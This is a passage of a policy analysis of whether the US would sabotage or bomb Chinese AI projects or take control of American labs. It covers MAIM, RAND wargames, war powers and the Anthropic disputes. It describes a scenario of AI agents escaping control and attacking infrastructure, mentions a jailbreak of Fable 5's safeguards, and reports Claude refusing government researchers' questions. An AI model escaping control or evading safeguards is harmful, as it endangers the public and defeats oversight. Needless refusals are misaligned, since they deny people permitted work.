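The obvious target for China would be TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which are close to the Chinese coast and far easier to bomb or blockade than data centres in Virginia or Texas. The world has ten or fewer advanced chip and packaging plants. By the strike model's estimate, destroying them would cut off more than 90 per cent of future AI compute for years.

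Losing those plants could reverse the effect of the American attack. The United States is ahead partly because it adds so many new chips each year. If the supply stopped, American labs would have to rely on the chips they already owned, while China would suffer less and rebuild with the help of its own industry. American labs might recover some of the loss if the US government concentrated chips in one project.

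Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Bombing mainland China would create such a crisis immediately, and Taiwan would probably have no say in the decision.

The economic damage would extend well beyond AI. Phones, cars and hospital equipment also contain chips made in Taiwan, and a war would interrupt most trade across the Pacific. The American data centre boom would also suffer, because insurers and lenders would have to treat each new site as a possible target. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a brief opportunity to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A war over China's data centres could end that opportunity.

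### Allies, negotiations and a hidden Chinese project

American export controls depend on allies such as the Netherlands. Japan and South Korea host American forces that China could attack in retaliation. These governments might support action against an obvious threat, but they would be less likely to accept a war over secret evidence about software, and an ally that felt deceived could stop enforcing export controls. The bombing might then destroy many of China's chips but make it easier for China to buy the tools to make new ones.

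An attack would also damage negotiations. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. After an attack, China might negotiate to stop the bombing, but it would have a strong reason to cheat on any agreement it signed. Repeated strikes, which gain the most time in the model, would make peace even harder to reach.

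According to the strike model paper, the victim would probably move its project into hardened sites under military or intelligence control. Iraq did much the same with its nuclear work after the Israeli raid of 1981. The new project would have fewer outside critics, and the United States would find it harder to observe and harder to bomb. The victim's leaders would also want AI powerful enough to protect them from the next attack, so they might accept more risk of losing control of it.

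If the United States bombed Chinese data centres in the mistaken belief that China was racing to superintelligence, China might well start racing afterwards.

### Whether the threat could work without the attack

A threat that Washington never had to carry out would avoid most of these costs, which is the hope behind MAIM. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published the best-known critique of the idea in 2025. Mazarr restated it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which makes four objections:

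- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- Neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
- A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike, so it has a reason to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

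The first objection seems overstated for a limited American attack. In the strike model, such an attack has dozens of targets, and the United States has enough conventional missiles to hit them. But if Washington also wanted to hit power plants, chip factories and every replacement data centre, there could easily be hundreds of targets.

The third objection does not fit well with Mazarr's own view of AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country gains absolute dominance at a single moment. If so, no country would become safe from attack at a single moment either. He can fairly reply that MAIM's supporters expect a sudden leap, and that he is describing what would follow if they were right.

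The fourth is the most persuasive, because it does not require anyone to want a war. Mazarr points out that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after being attacked, so there was little to gain from striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the danger would grow if labs became good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, since missiles would then be the only threat left.

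Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the threat has uses short of war. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagine China close to superintelligence and suggest that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes using the ability to sabotage as leverage for transparency. An AI could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, so the rival would not have to reveal its secrets.

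Such a threat could work even if Beijing thought an attack unlikely, but it will achieve less if China can recover easily. Suppose that refusing inspections is worth 10 units to China and that it would lose 60 in an attack. China should then accept inspections if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in six. If it expected to rebuild quickly and lose only 15, the chance would have to be above two in three.

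Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and harden its own sites, so that neither could gain much by breaking the promise. This would make an accidental war less likely, but it would also make a dangerous Chinese project harder to stop. Mazarr accepts that because he thinks the greater danger comes from a series of smaller harms, such as attacks by terrorists using AI.

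### What Jacob Stokes proposed

The idea of bombing Chinese data centres reached a wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Stokes of CNAS spoke at an online event about his report on AGI. He asked agencies to decide in advance what intelligence they needed, and said officials should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" (quoted in Global Times), as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons.

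The CNAS report discusses strikes as one option, including strikes before China has built AGI, but none of its nine recommendations is to carry out a strike. One recommendation is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, though Stokes admits that for decades American spies have not been organised to collect technological secrets.

The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is therefore accurate as long as readers notice the word "consider". Stokes was asking officials to prepare for a decision he thought they might one day face. His request is weak evidence that they would attack, and it suggests he thought the necessary planning had not yet been done.

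Global Times compared the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and said that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". A newspaper commentary does not commit Beijing to a particular response, but its description of data centres as civilian infrastructure would make it harder for Chinese leaders to treat an attack on them as a limited dispute over technology.

### What a delay is worth

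The value of the extra time depends on what the US government fears. If it fears Chinese domination, a two-year delay could be very useful, because American labs could keep working and use their own AI to build defences. Those defences would have to protect the country after China recovered, when China would have a much stronger reason to use its AI against the United States.

A delay does less to prevent loss of control. For it to help, researchers would have to learn how to make superintelligence safe in the time gained, and China would have to use what they learned. Some supporters of an international halt think the safety work could take decades, many times longer than any delay in the strike model. If American labs kept racing in the meantime, they might build the most dangerous system themselves.

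Under the threshold rule with a loss of 100 and a cost of 20, d, the chance that an attack averts the loss, has to exceed 0.2 even if the president is certain that the threat is real. The attack must first cause the expected delay, and the United States must then use that time to remove the danger. If the attack has an 80 per cent chance of causing the delay, the United States needs a better than one in four chance of using the time successfully.

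The United States could use the time to seek an inspection agreement that both countries trusted, which could address both fears, but the attack would make such an agreement harder to reach. A president would therefore need a plan for the years after the bombing that did not rely on Chinese goodwill, and would have to expect to bomb again if China rebuilt before the plan was complete.

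## How Washington would decide

Even with good evidence and a workable plan, a president could decide to do nothing. No president is known to have had to decide whether to attack a foreign AI project. The closest thing to an experiment is a crisis exercise, in which officials and analysts argue over an invented emergency as if it were real.

### RAND's exercise on a Chinese AGI programme

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes hundreds of "Day After AGI" simulations that its staff have run. In a typical one, 10 to 16 people spend two hours acting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials agree on advice for the president. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what to do, hear that the situation has changed, and discuss it again.

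*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario that comes closest to a decision about blocking China. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

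Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country with AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

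Many of the players' practical suggestions were meant to speed up American AI development. They often called for capital investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give American labs access to sensitive or classified data. Some considered measures that could have destabilised relations with China, but Predd and colleagues do not list support for bombing Chinese data centres among their main findings.

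In Root's simplest model of the race, by contrast, both countries choose sabotage. His players know what each outcome is worth to them, whereas participants in RAND's exercise could not agree on how much a Chinese AGI would harm the United States. They also had to judge whether China could build one in 12 months and whether the American company's claim was true. A real committee might struggle with the same technical questions. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) recommend giving the government access to more AI experts.

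In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, China suddenly takes the lead in using AI for hacking. Players in its six runs reportedly favoured an aggressive response. A Chinese hacking tool would threaten American networks immediately, so it is easier to see as an emergency than a research programme that might succeed next year.

Players in a different exercise, Intelligence Rising, tried to block China without force. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had stopped all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' choice is some evidence that people in this position turn to trade restrictions early. The higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement,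 so it is evidence only of what he expected China to do.

### An attack of unknown origin

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario tests how a government responds after AI has already done harm. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

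The 50 players included seven current or former senior officials and ten current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. What they recommended depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from moving in other places, such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
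- If an escaped AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

The first and last of these are hard to combine, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for help with an escaped AI. In all four runs, players wanted better ways to find out who had launched such an attack. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures.

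If an AI escaped from a Chinese lab and damaged American systems, Washington might mistake the accident for an act of war. The United States could then attack China just when it most needed Chinese engineers to help contain the AI. But if Washington recognized the escape as an accident, it could be less willing to use force against China, even though the danger had come from a Chinese project.

Players were ready to attack the AI itself once they knew it was loose. They suggested measures from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They doubted any of this would work, and many thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the AI had spread so far. They also said the United States had no plan for such a crisis. Without one, the government would lose time it could not spare if the AI was spreading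 by the hour.

### How well role-play predicts conduct

No lives depended on what the players in these exercises decided. They had two hours and no preparation, and they advised an imaginary president who never had to accept or reject their advice. RAND asked them for only "light roleplay", so they could depart from what the real official would probably say. Many were chosen because they knew about AI or had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

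The number of runs is also small. Even if 40 per cent of groups would normally favour a missile strike, all six groups in an exercise would reject one about 5 per cent of the time. Six rejections could therefore rule out the idea that nearly every group would want a strike, but they could not show that support for one was rare. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes the results harder to combine.

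Most wargames have these problems. According to a War on the Rocks article, even games that claim to be analytic normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables. The article recommends studying how and why players reach a decision as well as what they decide. RAND's exercises are more useful for this. They suggest that support for action against China would depend on whether officials believed the first AGI would bring a large advantage, how much they feared losing control of AI, and how long they thought they had.

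Serving politicians might behave differently from analysts. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two House committees. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 known Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The exercise was meant to improve American cyber defences, so it did not test whether Congress would support an attack on a Chinese lab.

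Forecasters can put a probability on an event, which an exercise cannot do, but the forecast is useful here only if it is about the right event. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. The answer would not show whether the United States would attack a foreign AI project, because the attacker could be someone else and the target would be infrastructure such as a power grid or a hospital.

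### What the president can order

American law gives the president more freedom to act than the slow debates of the 1960s might suggest, especially if the action is secret.

| Action | Who can order it | What Congress can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and sanctions | The president and his departments, under existing laws | Pass laws to tighten or loosen them |
| Covert sabotage | The president, in a written finding | Learn of it through a few members, who have no veto |
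| Military hacking | The president, or the defence secretary if the president has delegated the power | Receive notice within 48 hours of a sensitive operation |
| Air or missile strike | The president, as commander-in-chief | Receive a report within 48 hours and refuse to authorise fighting beyond 60 days |

To authorize a covert action, the president must sign a finding that it supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. He normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight congressional leaders. Congress could later refuse to fund the operation. An executive order forbids assassination, so a president who wanted to kill Chinese researchers would have to change the order or find a way around it.

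Military hacking needs even less paperwork, because a 2018 defence law treats secret military operations in cyberspace as ordinary military activity, which does not require a finding. The same law authorises the armed forces to respond to sustained cyberattacks by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Training an AI model is not a cyberattack, but Chinese hackers break into American networks often enough that government lawyers might be able to justify an operation against a Chinese AI project as a response.

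An open strike raises a constitutional problem, because only Congress can declare war. Since 2011 Justice Department lawyers have argued that a president can act alone when the operation serves an important national interest and its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of war. A strike on China would be hard to describe this way, since it could easily start a war. But Congress would have little chance to prevent it. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president has 48 hours to report an attack and 60 days to get approval for continued fighting, while missiles could destroy several data centres in one night.

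Recent practice also favours the president. Trump bombed Iran in June 2025 without asking Congress, and the Senate then voted 53 to 47 against a resolution that would have required congressional approval for further hostilities. Members of Congress might resist more strongly if the target could destroy American cities, but they would have to do so before the attack began.

International law is stricter. The UN Charter allows a country to use force if the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence against an armed attack. China could veto any authorisation. Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test requires a danger that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It comes from an 1837 dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed.

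A Chinese training run would almost never meet that test, because it might take months and the United States would have other choices, such as sabotage or negotiation. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent a future danger, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Since 2002 American governments have argued for a looser idea of imminence when an enemy might use weapons of mass destruction. A president could extend that argument to AI, although allies might not accept it.

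The law therefore does little to stop a determined president. It mainly makes secret measures easier to start than open ones.

### Staying ahead as official policy

The Trump administration's public documents are mostly about staying ahead of China in AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls global technological dominance a national security imperative. It proposes to build data centres faster, remove regulations and enforce chip controls more strictly. It also asks the government to evaluate Chinese models, but it does not propose to attack the companies that make them.

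Cyber policy is more aggressive. Matthew Ferren writes in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* that the administration planned to centre its national cybersecurity strategy on offensive operations. Officials spoke of retaliating against hackers and governments that had broken into American networks. Such operations would give the armed forces practice, and perhaps access to Chinese systems, that would help them sabotage an AI lab. But retaliating against hackers is a different decision from sabotaging a company because its research might become dangerous.

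In November 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States "must stay ahead". Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and claimed that they were behind any AI-based attack. He thought the best defence was for American labs to remain at the frontier.

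If Trump means what he says about winning, he resembles the players in Two Moonshots who believed in a first-mover advantage and wanted aggressive action. For now he is more restrained than they were, partly because he thinks the United States is "leading in AI by a lot". If he learned that China had caught up, his belief in a first-mover advantage could make an attack much more attractive to him.

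In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts do not expect China to suddenly face a profound disadvantage. He thinks this could change if one clear threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

Trump also cares about the economic cost of restraining AI. He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A war with China could easily destroy that much. But remarks like these are a risky basis for predicting how a president would behave in a crisis, and Trump's successor would have to deal with any takeover attempt after January 2029.

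We also cannot learn much from the absence of public threats, because a government preparing to sabotage Chinese labs would probably keep quiet about it. Public documents are better evidence about open strikes, because a president who wanted to deter China with missiles would have to let the Chinese government know.

### The talks with Beijing

The United States and China began to bargain over AI more seriously in the autumn of 2026. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

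The agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said either country could use it to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency had wanted a private channel to Beijing for dealing with an escaped AI. If the new channel works, Washington could be less likely to mistake a Chinese accident for an attack.

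Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

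None of this would keep China from building an AI capable of takeover. The agreement on military decisions is about how armies use AI, so China could honour it while training a superintelligence. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and told CNBC that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety regulations, but has also promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. He would probably have trouble accepting inspections of American labs, which China would almost certainly demand in return for inspections of its own.

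The talks could still change what Washington did in a crisis. The president could call Xi about a dangerous training run before resorting to sabotage. A warning might be enough if Chinese leaders also feared losing control of the system, but if they were trying to dominate the United States, they could use the talks to gain time. CNAS expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in tension, and advises policymakers to manage it instead of trying to resolve it.

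The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the administration would first try to develop AI faster than China, and would restrict China's supply of chips when it considered the political consequences acceptable. It has applied those restrictions unevenly, for example by approving sales of H200 chips to China. Bargaining has also become part of its policy. So far this has produced a way to communicate but no limit on what either country may build. The evidence that the administration would openly attack a Chinese AI project is much weaker than the evidence for any of these responses.

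### The case for not attacking

A president could also decline to attack because he had a better plan. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. It proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Karl Mueller was also one of the RAND critics of MAIM.

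Frelinger and Mueller present Rideout as an alternative to winning the race or slowing it down. They reject the expectation driving an all-out race, that the first country with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If that expectation is wrong, the United States can tolerate being second for a while, and should concentrate on avoiding a disaster and keeping as many options open as possible.

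Preparation could make an attack unnecessary, as the threshold rule used earlier shows. If an open strike would itself cause a loss of 20 and had an even chance of averting a loss of 100, the president would have to be more than 40 per cent sure that the threat was real. If better defences cut the threatened loss to 50, he would have to be more than 80 per cent sure. If they cut it below 40, the strike would not be worthwhile even if he was certain.

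Washington could also begin preparing on weaker evidence than it would need for bombing. A strike on a harmless project could start a needless war, whereas secure communications and backup power would be useful against ordinary hackers even if China never built AGI. Washington would need to begin before the evidence was strong, because protecting a country's infrastructure takes years. If it waited for proof of a Chinese breakthrough, it would probably be too late.

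The strategy is least convincing if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage. No realistic amount of hardening would then reduce the loss enough, and a president who had relied on Rideout might have given up his last chance to strike. Frelinger and Mueller could reply that the strike might fail too and would bring a war much sooner.

Loss of control is difficult for the same reason. The Robot Insurgency players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. These might help the country survive an escaped AI with limited abilities, but would protect it much less against one that could get around every defence. An American president who shared that fear would have the same reason to stop a careless American project as a careless Chinese one.

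## Whether the United States will take control of its own AI companies first

A president who feared superintelligence could act against an American lab far more easily than against a Chinese project, because the lab could not retaliate with military force. Some people expect the US government to go further and take control of the leading labs before anyone builds AI that could take over.

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership or operational control of a company. In soft nationalisation, shareholders keep the company, but the state gets much of the control through contracts, orders, equity stakes, vetoes and security rules.

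### What state control would change

State control would probably help most against theft, which could undo most of the delay from chip controls and sabotage. Officials running a lab could require security clearances, keep the weights on isolated computers and move the research to guarded sites. These measures would lower the risk but not remove it. Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos even though the army had fenced off the site.

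Officials inside a lab would also see automated AI research as it happened, which would help them recognise it in China. They could pool the chips of several companies, as a government might after an attack. Because the government could halt its own labs, it could also propose to Beijing that both countries halt, which it might struggle to promise if it only regulated the labs.

A single American project under military guard would also have serious drawbacks. It would look like a bid for dominance, and Beijing might respond by racing or by sabotaging the project. Chinese military researchers already treat Google DeepMind as an extension of the American state, so government control might alarm them less than it would alarm America's allies.

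A takeover would also slow the work while companies merged, staff waited for clearances and managers argued about whose methods to keep. If the United States were eight months ahead and the reorganisation delayed it by six, its lead would shrink to two months. Washington would then be more likely to face a close Chinese rival, which is when blocking matters most.

### From a veto to full ownership

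| Form of control | Legal route | What officials gain |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over a release | Export controls | Power to stop foreigners, and in practice everyone, from using a model |
| Pressure as a customer | Contracts and security designations | Influence over a company that wants government business |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act | First claim on products a company already sells |
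| Minority stake | A deal with the company, perhaps with a new law | A share of the profits, and usually no say in research |
| Operational control | Probably a new law | Power to direct training, staff and security |
| Full ownership | A new law, and payment to the shareholders | All of this, permanently |

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with the forms near the top of such a list, and that by this definition it has already begun. The definition is so broad that it would cover most arms manufacturers, which depend on one customer and need its permission to export. Blocking an adversary's project depends on whether officials can direct a lab's training, see its unreleased systems and guard its weights, and none of the top four forms lets them do all three.

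The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. He could use it to claim chips or computing time for a national project. Using it to make a lab train a new kind of model would be harder, because the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not normally supply. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

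### Limits on a seizure

President Truman acted without such a power in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do it. A few years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

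Lawyers still use Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. A president who seized a frontier lab on his own authority would therefore have a weak legal case, but the ruling would hardly restrain one who had persuaded Congress to pass a law authorising the seizure. A court might take weeks to end an illegal seizure, which could be long enough for the government to copy a model's weights.

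The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at the market price. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a report that Anthropic plans to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion. Buying both companies at those prices would cost about $2.85 trillion, roughly 40 per cent of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would also take on their spending commitments, including at least $518 billion that Anthropic has reportedly agreed to spend on computing over the next decade.

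Congress could borrow the money to buy the companies, as it has borrowed for wars. But once millions of savers own shares in them, many more people would oppose a forced sale.

Staff are a harder problem because the government cannot buy them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens who could not easily get a security clearance. If the government took a lab's weights and buildings but lost half the researchers, it would control the current model but might fall behind on the next one.

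### The Manhattan Project as a model

The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for a state monopoly on a dangerous technology. The army took charge of American work on the bomb in 1942. It paid for the laboratories and factories, but private companies such as DuPont built and ran many of the factories under contract, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the monopoly permanent. It transferred the programme to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made the government the owner of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government. The secrecy rules stopped the United States from sharing this information even with Britain, whose scientists had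 helped build the bomb. Congress did not allow private companies to own reactors until 1954.

A modern law could copy several of these provisions. It could require a licence for very large training runs, make some research results secret by default, and leave companies to operate the data centres.

The precedent fits badly in other ways. In 1946 there was no private nuclear industry to nationalise, because the government had paid for nearly everything and was the only customer. AI companies are privately owned and sell to customers worldwide, and those sales help pay for the next model, so a state monopoly that ended them would have to replace the income. The Manhattan Project also recruited its scientists during a world war, when many of them feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

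Officials could own and count uranium because it is a physical material. Model weights and research ideas are much easier to copy, and thousands of people outside government already know how to train a frontier model. The 1946 monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from testing an atomic bomb three years later, and a monopoly on AI research would start with far less secrecy.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

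The best-known prediction of a government project is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected officials to become frightened in about 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working at a secure site.

He argued that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence, because its security would be too weak to keep out Chinese spies and a few executives would hold a power that belonged under a proper chain of command. He imagined labs joining more or less voluntarily, and compared the result to the Pentagon's relationship with big contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

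The forecast's deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call it wrong. The alarm he predicted came roughly on time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe was comparing the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But there is no public sign of a government project. The government has fought with one lab and bargained with another, and in September it left all of them to supervise themselves.

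### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began because Anthropic would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Months of negotiation failed, and in February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that the Pentagon had threatened both to declare the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. He pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as dangerous and the second as indispensable. The Pentagon carried out the first on 3 March, when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*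 (2026) explains. Such a designation lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

The courts reached different results under the two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her ruling also stopped Trump from banning the company across the whole government, and stopped Hegseth from forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic at all, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

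The rulings differed because the two laws treat motive differently. The judges in Washington did not dispute that the law in the San Francisco case required a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. They held that their own law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires only that the Pentagon's fear be reasonable. The relevant issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a phrase quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The evidence included an instance of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at a government agency.

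Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has won the right to stop buying from Anthropic, but that does not give it control of the company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it has kept its restrictions and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If losing that much did not change its policy, the government cannot easily force a lab to do dangerous or secret work by refusing to buy from it. Removing Claude also leaves the armed forces with less experience of one of the most capable American models.

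The ruling does give the government more leverage in the future. A lab that builds limits into its models now knows that the courts may treat those limits as a security risk, even if its motives are good. A company that depended more on federal contracts than Anthropic does might give in to the government.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government's strongest action against a lab came on 12 June, when it directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company did this because it had to be sure of complying.

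The two models are the same underlying system. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had some of them removed and went to fewer customers. The government seems to have been worried about a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response when problems came to light, calling it reckless. The directive gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

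Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 18 days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

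National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The episode shows that officials can take a leading model off the market in one evening under existing law, without owning any of the company. Judging by Anthropic's account, they will also do so on fairly thin evidence. This contrasts sharply with the years of debate over China's bomb, though the officials in June did not have to fear retaliation.

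The order affected the use of a finished model and left Anthropic free to train the next one. But if the ban on foreign employees had lasted, it would have kept some of the company's researchers from working with its best system, which might have slowed the American progress the ban was meant to protect.

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, although Altman complained that the process was not optimal. Trump also signed an executive order that lets developers offer new models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and covers only models that a company is about to release. A lab could use a system to automate its own research for months before that point, so the scheme would not show Washington the unreleased AI it would most need to see.

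Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". The government can impose restrictions, but it has no settled way of deciding when to do so.

### A stake in OpenAI and an accord at the White House

Serious talk of public ownership began the same month. On 5 June Trump told reporters that a partnership between the public and the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Four weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, and had suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, says the shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money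 and pays dividends. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

A stake of that size would give officials little control over research. In 2025 the government bought about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and got no seat on the board. A stake might also weaken supervision, because a government that profits from a company has a reason not to investigate it closely. Kalash would reduce this conflict by putting the shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power, but the government then could not use the stake to direct a lab.

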